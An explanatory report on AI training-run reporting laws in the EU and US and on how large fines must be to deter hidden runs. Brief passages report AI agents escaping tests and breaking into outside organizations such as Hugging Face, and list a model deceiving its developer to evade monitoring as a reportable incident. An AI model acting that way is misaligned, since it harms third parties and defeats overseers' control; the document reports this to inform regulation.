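# Penalties and enforcement for AI training-run reporting laws

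## Reporting duties for frontier training and the ways to break them

Training-run reporting laws require companies that build very large artificial intelligence models to give a government information about that work. The information may cover the computation used to train a model, the data centers where the training happens, the model's dangers, or accidents along the way. The United States had such a requirement, by executive order, from 2023 until January 2025, and the European Union has one now. Three American states take a related approach, requiring developers to disclose safety plans, new releases and incidents, and a bill in Congress would do the same. All of these legal obligations are reporting duties. Some of the firms subject to them are among the richest in the world, so a fine that would close an ordinary business may barely affect them.

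### Counting operations

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially modifies an AI model. During the run, a program feeds the model text or other data, measures its errors and adjusts its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. Lawmakers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, which roughly tracks the run's cost and the model's capability and which a developer can estimate before starting.

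There are two ways to estimate the number of operations in a training run. The first uses the model's design. In a standard language model, each weight takes part in about six operations for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 1 trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. The second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the number of seconds they run. If each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of it, about 29,000 chips reach 10^26 operations in 100 days.

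Most American legal texts set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and whether a training run near that threshold crosses it can depend on how fast the chips ran. Chips that do 8.8 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at 35% of top speed would pass 10^26 at 40%. A regulator needs the firm's logs to tell which speed is right.

The total also depends on which stages count. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting, counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification. A developer that spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning passes the 10^26 threshold partway through the second stage. The definition does not mention computation used for abandoned trial runs or machine-written training text.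 It is also unclear how the bill treats a firm that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations but stops at a quarter of that, because a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but a model becomes a frontier model only once its training has used more than 10^26 operations.

### Why governments want early notice

A government that first learns of a model on release day may be months late. By then the developer may already have used the model internally and thieves may have copied its weights, and nobody can recall weights once a firm has posted them online. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls unprecedented. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for public release and took it to the Trump administration on April 7, according to *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*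 (Steidler, 2026). Anthropic gave that warning voluntarily, and a reporting duty is meant to get the same warning from companies that would rather keep quiet.

Testing can also cause damage. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a letter in which Senator Josh Hawley questioned OpenAI about a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An OpenAI test had triggered the attack, and Hawley called it "reckless".

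There are two serious objections to early reports. A developer's plans for future training are among its most valuable secrets, and a government office that collects them from every leading firm becomes a target for spies. Operation counts also become a worse measure of danger over time, because better methods get more capability out of the same computation. These objections don't rule out early reports, but they mean that the regulator has to protect what it collects and somebody has to keep revising the threshold.

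### The American requirement of 2023 to 2025

OpenAI was openly advocating licenses for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. On October 30 of that year, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required reports rather than licenses. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, and told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

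The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made these reports quarterly. Companies would have reported any run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS could then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal also covered clusters with fast internal networks that could exceed 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a run reaches 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

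President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finished the rule. Washington instead has a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which the White House outlined to a handful of technology companies in August 2026. LaCasse reports that the White House had not published the details as of mid-September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain them.

### What each current regime makes a developer report

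Only the European regime requires notice of training itself.

| Regime | Status | What the developer reports | Notice of training itself? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Applies since August 2025 | That a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, new releases, incidents, risks from internal use | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Safety framework, new releases, incidents | No |
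| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Safety framework, new releases, incidents, audits | No |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Safety framework, new releases, incidents, risks from internal use, audits, ownership and contacts | No |

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. Developers budget their computation in advance, so the duty can arise before training starts. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the threshold on the tenth day. But the Act governs providers that place models on the EU market, so a firm that trains a model purely for its own research can argue that it has no duty to notify the Commission.

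California's law requires large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing risk and file summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) explains. The summaries cover models used inside the company. All frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours. Neither state requires developers to report the date, size or location of a training run.

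Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law built on the same template, with close to the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). It requires public transparency reports for new frontier models, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that it places most of its burden on developers above the same $500 million threshold. Its main new requirement is an outside audit, which starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three states cap fines at a few million dollars per violation.

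A company in San Francisco can train a model on 29,000 chips for 100 days without having to report to California that the run is under way. The first filing that covers the new model may be a quarterly summary submitted after staff have begun to use it. An American rule against hiding training runs would first have to require companies to report them.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The federal bill would not create that duty either, though it comes close. It sorts companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

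A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. These incidents include theft of the weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

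A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit and, normally every three months, summarize the catastrophic risks of its internal models. It may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the firm's names, offices, owners and contact people. It has no place for a training run's size or timing, so it doesn't serve as notice of training, even though the rule includes the word "develop."

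A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending over the same period becomes a very large frontier developer and must retain a licensed outside body to assess its safety work continuously. That body reports to the Under Secretary at least every six months.

A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product therefore stays in the lowest tier however much it trains, and if it never deploys a model, it has to send the government only incident reports. The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the bill allows the thresholds to be raised but not lowered.

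### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. That draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because of the override. The FRONTIER Act keeps a version of that override. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, a clause aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress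 passed the bill, the federal duties might be the only ones left to enforce in the United States.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it was referred that day to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. In early September, the bill tracker LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. Whitford (2026) reported in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* that Trahan was still urging Energy and Commerce to take it up. By September 17, no AI bill that had cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

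In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a rival text that Semafor's sources called the only viable option before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

### Four ways to break a reporting duty

A hypothetical developer with $60 billion in annual revenue spends $2 billion on a 100-day training run. In this example, a rule like the 2024 BIS proposal is in force, alongside duties like those in the FRONTIER Act.

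**Not filing.** The firm starts the run and tells nobody. This is the hardest breach to find because officials have no document to check, and the only evidence is in power bills, chip orders and the memories of staff. More subtly, a firm can split the work into two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations and treat each as too small to report. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, this fails if the second run starts from the first run's weights, since the two runs then count together. It may succeed if the second run trains a new model on the first model's output.

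**Filing late.** The federal bill gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Suppose a firm's security team sees signs on a Monday morning that someone has copied the weights, and the firm reports the theft the next Monday. The report is four days late if Monday's signs were enough for a reasonable belief, but on time if the team had only a vague suspicion until Saturday. Most disputes about lateness will probably be about when the 72 hours began.

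A firm can **file a false report**, for example by reporting 9 × 10^25 operations when its logs show 1.4 × 10^26, or by writing that outsiders tested the released model when they tested an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or convey a false impression in a transparency report, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That clause does not cover incident reports or the quarterly summaries of internal risk, which are the filings most likely to describe an unreleased model. For those, prosecutors would have to rely on general laws against lying to the government.

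A firm can obstruct an inquiry by deleting the training logs an investigator asks for or by telling engineers not to talk. The bill lets a developer make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. This is sensible protection for secrets, but a developer can easily use it to stall.

### Civil, criminal and court-ordered remedies

A civil penalty is money owed to the government for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. The government usually has to show only that the violation more likely than not occurred. A criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and can end in prison for individuals and fines for the company. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, such as to file a missing report, and a firm that disobeys it can be punished for contempt of court. A single missing report can lead to more than one of these.

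Laws also differ in what the government must prove about the firm's state of mind. Suppose the invented firm files no report because an engineer left reinforcement learning out of the total. Under strict liability, the firm owes the penalty however careful it was. Under a negligence standard, the government must show that a reasonably careful firm would have caught the mistake, perhaps because an internal dashboard displayed the full figure. If the law requires knowledge, the government must show that somebody at the firm knew the true total. In criminal law, willfulness usually means that the person also knew the conduct was unlawful, though courts in civil cases often accept reckless disregard of the law.

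The FRONTIER Act mixes these standards. Its general penalty for reporting failures, up to $1 million per violation per day, specifies no state of mind, so on its face a firm could owe it for an honest miscount. The ban on false transparency reports applies only to firms that act knowingly. Criminal liability applies only to violations of emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue to halt work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, any violation of such an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

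## How large a penalty must be to deter

A penalty of $1 million a day would ruin most businesses. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The hypothetical developer with $60 billion in annual revenue, called the example firm from here on, takes almost nine. These comparisons don't settle whether a fine will work, because a very rich firm may have little to gain from breaking a rule, in which case a small fine can be enough.

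### The gain divided by the chance of punishment

The economic theory of deterrence in its modern form goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person offends if the offense offers more, on average, than the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Becker wrote the expected value of an offense as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

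where p is the chance of conviction, Y is the income from the offense, f is the punishment in money terms, and U converts money into satisfaction. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, reduce this to a simpler rule for anyone who cares only about the average sum of money. Such a person offends if the gain, g, exceeds the expected penalty, p × f. It follows that a firm that weighs only money complies when

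f ≥ g / p

Suppose the example firm gains $200 million by hiding its training run and faces a 25% detection probability, meaning the chance that someone discovers the violation and the firm has to pay. The penalty then has to reach $200 million / 0.25, or $800 million. If the firm could hide many such runs under that penalty, it would gain $200 million three times in four and lose a net $600 million the fourth time, for an average of zero. With a penalty of $100 million, the expected penalty is only $25 million, so hiding the run is worth $175 million on average.

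The 25% detection probability covers every step from the violation to the payment of the fine. A regulator with a 50% chance of noticing the run and a 50% chance of then winning the case has a 25% chance overall, so good lawyers can help a firm as much as hiding the run well. The calculation assumes that the firm keeps its $200 million even when caught. If discovery wipes out the gain, a fine of $600 million is enough, because the firm then has a 75% chance of gaining $200 million and a 25% chance of losing $600 million.

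The required penalty changes quickly with either number.

| Gain from hiding the run | 5% detection | 10% detection | 25% detection | 50% detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $1 billion | $500 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| $200 million | $4 billion | $2 billion | $800 million | $400 million |
| $1 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |

Detection rates for other offenses vary widely. Polinsky and Shavell give the likelihood of arrest for burglary as 13.8%, and the share of individual tax returns that the US government audited in 1995 as 1.7%. For accounting fraud, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) compares 585 federal enforcement actions with 1,455 corrected financial statements to get a rough detection rate of 40%. The true rate could be higher or lower, because some corrections were innocent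 and undiscovered fraud appears in neither count. The example firm would need to face a penalty of nearly $12 billion at the tax-audit rate, but only about $500 million at the fraud rate.

In the formula, a 1% chance of paying $20 billion deters as well as a 25% chance of paying $800 million. Catching offenders costs money and raising a fine is almost free, so in Polinsky and Shavell's simplest model the government should set the highest fine an offender can pay and look for violations less often. Becker, however, reports a common view among people who work in courts that the probability of punishment matters more than its severity, though he adds that no prominent theory explained why. A separate reason to favor detection for training-run reports is that the government wants the information while the model is still in training, and a huge fine two years after the release doesn't provide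 it.

### What a firm gains by hiding a run

The example's $200 million is an assumption, but reporting could plausibly cost a firm that much. Suppose officials have questions about a report, and the firm delays the model's release for a week to answer them. If the model would earn $20 million a day in profit, and customers go to a rival rather than wait, the delay costs $140 million. If the filing leaked and competitors learned the run's size and timing, the firm might lose another $50 million. Staff time and extra tests might cost $10 million.

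The delay is the most doubtful item, because the 2024 BIS proposal did not make firms wait for approval, and a firm can answer questions while it trains. Without the delay, the gain falls to $60 million and the required penalty to $240 million. The cost of leaks depends partly on how well the regulator protects its files. Better security gives firms less reason to hide information, so it can reduce the fine needed to deter them.

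These sums leave out the value of the model itself because the firm spends $2 billion on the run and ends up with the model whether or not it files a report. If the model earns $10 billion in profit, that money is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Dividing the $10 billion by 0.25 would give a penalty of $40 billion, which is 50 times too large.

The value of the model no longer cancels out if reporting a run could lead to the firm losing the model. Suppose the government can order a halt to a dangerous run, and the firm sees a 10% chance that its report will lead to such an order. If a halt would cost the firm the full $10 billion, hiding the run is worth up to $1 billion more, and the required penalty rises from $800 million to as much as $4.8 billion. The true figure is somewhat lower, since officials who discover a hidden run could halt it too. Firms gain more from hiding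 a run when the government has more power to act on reports, so a fine that is large enough for a paperwork duty will be too small if a report can lead to a halt.

Some firms will miss a filing through carelessness. If a report takes $50,000 of lawyers' time and the firm has nothing to hide, a $200,000 penalty with a 25% chance of detection is enough, even for a company that earns that much in two minutes. The state laws' caps of a few million dollars are probably high enough for such cases. But at the same odds, a $1 million penalty deters a firm with something to hide only if it would gain no more than $250,000 by hiding it.

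### Setting the fine by the harm

Polinsky and Shavell would base the fine on the harm rather than the gain. If the fine equals the harm divided by the detection probability, a party breaks the rule only when its gain exceeds the harm. Suppose hiding a run adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, so with a 25% chance of detection the fine is $400 million. The example firm still hides its run, because it gains $200 million and expects to pay $100 million on average. In their model this is a good outcome, because the firm's gain exceeds the expected harm to everyone else.

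Basing the fine on harm would be odd for a reporting duty. Officials want the reports partly because they can't estimate the risks without them, so they have no sound figure for the harm. Much of the firm's $200 million would otherwise have gone to its rivals, so it is also a poor measure of any benefit to society. If the aim is to receive every report, the firm's gain is a better starting point for setting the fine.

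Their analysis does support penalizing a failure to report instead of waiting for a disaster. In one of their examples, a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. A $1 million fine for using the tank deters the owner as much as a $10 million fine for a rupture, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it. No AI developer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

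### When the size of the firm matters

Revenue does not appear in the formula. Two developers with revenues of $6 billion and $60 billion, each with $200 million to gain and a 25% chance of being caught, both need to face an $800 million penalty. That is about seven weeks of revenue for the smaller firm and five days for the larger one. The penalty deters both equally as long as they care only about money, though the larger firm's lighter burden may look unfair.

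The gain does depend on the firm's size, though. A firm with ten times as many customers may earn ten times as much from a release one week earlier, so the part of the penalty that offsets this gain should grow with the firm. The cost of filling in the forms hardly grows with size.

A firm may also be too poor to pay a fine large enough to deter it. A startup with $300 million in assets can lose no more than that, so with a 25% chance of detection its expected penalty is at most $75 million. If it gains $200 million by hiding a run, no fine will deter it. For such cases, Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining the firm as much as it can pay and then considering prison. Few firms that can afford a frontier training run are this poor, but a rich parent company could conduct the run through a subsidiary with few assets, and a fine on the subsidiary alone would fail for the same reason.

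Smaller firms may be deterred by smaller penalties. If satisfaction in Becker's equation rises with the logarithm of wealth, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. A penalty of about $620 million would then deter a firm worth $1 billion from taking the $200 million gamble. For a firm worth $300 billion, the figure would stay very close to $800 million, because a loss of that size is a tiny share of its wealth.

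Political attention is harder to quantify. A famous company that hides a run risks hearings and hostile letters like the one OpenAI received from Senator Hawley, and journalists and former employees watch it more closely. But it also has more lobbyists and better lawyers. Which effect is larger probably varies by case.

### Managers who don't pay the fine

The formula treats a firm as a single decision-maker, but the person who decides whether to file has different finances from the firm's. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) point out in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review, that offenses that serve a company's goals may also benefit the individual through promotions or bonuses. Suppose an executive will get a $5 million bonus if the model ships this quarter, and has a 25% chance of losing a job worth $8 million if the truth comes out. By not filing, the executive expects to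 gain $5 million and lose $2 million, and raising the company's fine from $800 million to $8 billion changes neither figure.

A corporate fine affects this executive only if the owners pass it on. Shareholders who stand to lose $800 million have good reason to demand contracts that let the company take back bonuses after a violation, or to give the filing decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the release date. But they may not know about the run either. Conversely, a compliance officer who would be blamed for a missed report but gets no share of the $200 million will tend to be more careful than the shareholders would like.

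### A fine can look like a price

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from child care. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks of observation, six centers chosen at random began to charge parents 10 shekels, under $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centers rose from an average of 8 a week per center to about 16 during the fine, and stayed high after the centers dropped it in week 17. The four centers that never introduced a fine showed no noticeable change.

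Gneezy and Rustichini favor the explanation that parents learned something from the fine. Before it, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and may have feared that the center would turn their child away. Afterward, they knew that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. A law that sets a $1 million penalty for a missing report, and no other consequence, could have a similar effect. A developer that had worried about how officials might react could then plan for a known cost of $1 million.

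Gneezy and Rustichini's study supports only limited conclusions about these penalties. The parents knew that staff would notice if they were late, the fine was tiny, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a very large fine would stop lateness altogether. An $800 million penalty is already set with the developer's financial calculations in mind. The study is useful for fines of a few million dollars, where the remedy is to leave firms uncertain about the consequences of a second or third violation.

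### Damage to reputation

Lost reputation can cost a company far more than the fine. Karpoff and colleagues studied all 585 firms that US authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. The firms' legal penalties averaged $23.5 million, and their market values fell by an average of 38% as the news came out. Karpoff and colleagues attributed two-thirds of that fall to lost reputation, meaning worse terms from customers, suppliers and investors, and the rest to expected legal penalties and investors correcting for false accounts. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. If a hidden training run had the same effect, a fine of about $94 million would bring the total loss to $800 million.

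Reputational damage would probably deter reporting violations less than it deters wrongs against a company's own customers or investors. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) examined 40 British cases from 2001 to January 2011. British regulators then normally announced the violation and the penalty together, which makes the market's reaction easier to measure. The average reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but it came entirely from the 26 cases in which a company had wronged its own customers or investors. In the 14 cases with other victims, share prices did not fall.

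Those 14 cases include companies that failed to report transactions in other firms' securities, about the closest parallel in the study to a developer that fails to report a training run. The reputational loss was also proportionally smaller for larger companies. Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded in a VoxEU column that regulatory penalties should be much greater where the victims are third parties. The sample is small, but the logic is sound. A developer that conceals a theft of its customers' data may well lose those customers, but few would leave because it failed to report a training run to the Commerce Department.

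### Penalties that are too high

Since nobody knows the true gain or detection probability, a legislature might be tempted to set the penalty at $80 billion and be safe. The trouble is that regulators make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell show that with errors, a firm offends if

g > (1 − a − c) × p × f

where p is now only the chance of an investigation, a is the chance that a guilty firm gets off, and c is the chance that an innocent one is wrongly punished. With a at 20% and c at 5%, the example firm's required penalty rises from $800 million to about $1.07 billion. Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence because a firm that may have to pay anyway has less to lose by offending.

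An honest firm in this example has a 1.25% chance of a wrongful fine (25% times 5%). A $1.07 billion fine would therefore cost it about $13 million on average, while an $80 billion fine would cost it $1 billion, half the price of the training run. Firms can make honest mistakes when the total depends on which stages of training count and how fast the chips ran.

Firms can protect themselves from large penalties by reporting too much. If a filing costs $100,000 and reveals nothing sensitive, a firm facing an $800 million penalty with a 25% chance of detection should file whenever it sees more than one chance in 2,000 that the duty applies. Excess reports of training runs do little harm, because so few companies come near 10^26 operations. Excess incident reports are a bigger problem, because a developer that reports every strange login as a possible theft of its weights could easily make the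 report of a real theft hard to find.

Higher fines also make concealment more worthwhile, as Polinsky and Shavell note. If doubling the penalty to $1.6 billion leads the example firm to hide its run so well that the chance of detection drops to 12.5%, the expected penalty is still $200 million. The maximum penalty should also be higher for a cover-up than for a late report, so that a firm that has missed its deadline still has something to lose by deleting the logs.

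Finally, a firm can train somewhere else. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) cites earlier research which found that companies placed less of their production in states with stricter environmental rules. A developer that intends to obey the law might still move to avoid the burden of reporting and the risk of a wrongful fine. If reporting costs it $200 million and moving the run abroad costs $150 million, it will move even if the penalty for hiding is modest. Firms can easily escape a duty that depends on where the chips are, but it is harder to escape one that depends on where they sell the model, as in the EU.

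### What happened after real fines

Shimshack and Ward provide some of the best evidence that fines work. They used monthly pollution records from 217 large American pulp and paper mills, overseen by 23 state and federal authorities, to measure how violations changed after an authority fined a mill. In the year after an additional fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. Nearly all of this drop came from the fine's effect on the regulator's reputation. Other mills in the state improved almost as much as the mill that was fined.

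Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine. The size of the fine mattered little. A 1% larger fine was associated with a 0.11% lower violation rate, so doubling a fine would cut violations by only about 7% if the relationship held that far. The regulator's willingness to fine anyone at all seems to have mattered more. In later work, Shimshack and Ward (2008) found that fines can significantly reduce pollution even in an industry where most plants already comply.

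Research on corporate crime in general is less encouraging. Simpson and colleagues gathered 265 studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affect corporate offending. Punishments tended to reduce it, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and effects were associated with the least rigorous studies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a summary on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, reports that punitive sanctions had no significant effect on offending by companies, as opposed to individuals, across 10 cross-sectional studies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016) pooled 58 studies and found a consistent deterrent effect only where authorities combined several measures.

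The fines behind these averages were often low, so the averages don't refute the formula. Polinsky and Shavell cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations equaled 33% of the harm the corporations had caused. When detection is also far from certain, fines of that size will often be smaller than the formula requires. But the averages are evidence against any plan that relies almost entirely on a large statutory fine.

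Unlike AI developers, the paper mills disclosed their violations in monthly reports, and their employees could go to prison for misreporting, which gave them a strong reason to tell the truth. Shimshack and Ward also left out fines for paperwork and reporting errors. Their result therefore applies best to developers that already file reports but do so late or carelessly, and much less to a firm that keeps an entire run secret.

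The small number of frontier developers could help a regulator at first, since all of them would hear about the first fine within hours. The deterrent effect would be harder to sustain. Among the mills, a fine reduced violations by about 64% in the first year but only 27% in the second. With a handful of developers to police, rather than hundreds of mills, a regulator could go years without a case that justifies a fine, and by then firms may have stopped expecting one.

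## What the fine is measured against: flat sums, revenue, compute cost or gain

A legislature has to set the maximum fine before anyone knows which firm will break the rule or what that firm will gain. A fine of $800 million would deter the example firm, but that number is little use in a statute because the right figure for the next developer might be $50 million or $4 billion. Lawmakers have four main ways to set the statutory maximum, the highest penalty a law allows for one violation. They can name a flat sum or tie the maximum to the firm's revenue, the cost of the computation, or the money at stake.

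### Flat sums

California's cap of $1 million per violation is a flat sum. Prosecutors don't need the firm's accounts or an estimate of its gain to calculate the maximum, and the firm can't lower it by moving money between subsidiaries. The firm can still dispute the number of violations, for example by arguing that missing four quarterly reports on one run is a single violation.

A flat fine shrinks relative to a firm's revenue as the firm grows. Inflation of 3% a year also takes about a quarter off the value of $1 million in a decade, which a legislature can fix by indexing the fine to prices. But indexing doesn't keep up with a developer whose revenue doubles every year, a 32-fold increase in five years. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a firm at the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, and less than 0.002% for the example firm.

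A flat sum is also easy to bargain down. New York's RAISE Act originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The legislature cut these to $1 million and $3 million to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original $30 million was less than 4% of the fine needed to deter the example firm.

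### A share of revenue

The EU AI Act ties the maximum fine to revenue, which European law calls turnover. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €15 million for providers with turnover below €500 million, though the Commission can always impose less.

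The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct, so a firm that made a reasonable mistake owes nothing. The grounds are breaking the Act's rules, withholding requested information or giving false answers, ignoring an order to fix a problem, and refusing access to a model that officials want to test. If the example firm never notified the Commission of a run that the Act covers, its maximum fine would be $1.8 billion.

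The cap is the same for a false answer as for the original breach. A firm that has missed its notification deadline and then receives a request for information from the Commission already faces a fine of up to 3% of turnover, and lying in reply doesn't clearly raise that limit. Elsewhere the Act sets a lower cap for misleading the authorities, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025).

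Revenue is a practical base because auditors check it, it grows with the firm, and a regulator can look it up without knowing about the hidden run. But it measures the firm's size rather than the seriousness of the offense. A supermarket chain with $60 billion in sales and a 2% profit margin earns $1.2 billion a year, so a maximum fine over one experimental model would exceed its annual profit.

Firms can also influence the figure. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of model access through a cloud company that keeps 20%. If accounting rules let the developer report only the $8 billion it keeps, the cap falls by $60 million. The choice of year matters more for fast-growing firms. If revenue rises from $6 billion to $60 billion in a year, the cap rises from $180 million to $1.8 billion. In European competition law, "preceding year" usually means the year before the decision rather than the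 year before the offense. If the same meaning applies here, dragging out the case helps a firm only if its revenue is shrinking.

### The Commission's first cases

The Commission's power to fine these providers began on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Most of the Act's other penalties had taken effect a year earlier. For models on the market before August 2025, the power to fine starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

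Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for the providers of the most capable models. In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests during the summer and broken into outside organizations, including Hugging Face. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No fine has followed yet, so it is not known how close to 3% the Commission will set one.

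These cases could also show whether the rules cover activity inside a laboratory. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act exempts research, although Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. A firm that hides a training run would probably argue that the research exemption covers it, and if that argument succeeded, a fine based on 3% of its revenue would not apply.

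The European Commission must send a firm its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then gives the firm at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

### A share of the compute cost

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have capped the civil penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for any later violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computation to train, so the cap on a first violation would have started at about $10 million for a newly trained model.

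The calculation used average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, rather than the developer's own costs. Suppose a firm runs 278,000 of its own chips for 100 days, or about 667 million chip-hours. At a market price of $3 an hour, the run is valued at $2 billion, even if the firm's own costs are lower. The market price is open to dispute, since customers who rent thousands of chips for a year pay less per hour than those who rent a few chips for a few hours. At $2 an hour the 10% cap is $133 million, and at $4 it is $267 million.

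A fine based on compute cost rises with the size of the training run and also reaches laboratories that have no customers. But the regulator needs to know the size of a run that the firm has hidden. If the firm deletes its logs and investigators can prove only half of the computation, the maximum fine halves too. The firm could also argue that the computing power behind failed trial runs and machine-written training data wasn't "used to train" the model. And if inspectors find the run on the tenth of its 100 days, the firm has used only $200 million of computation and the cap is $20 million.

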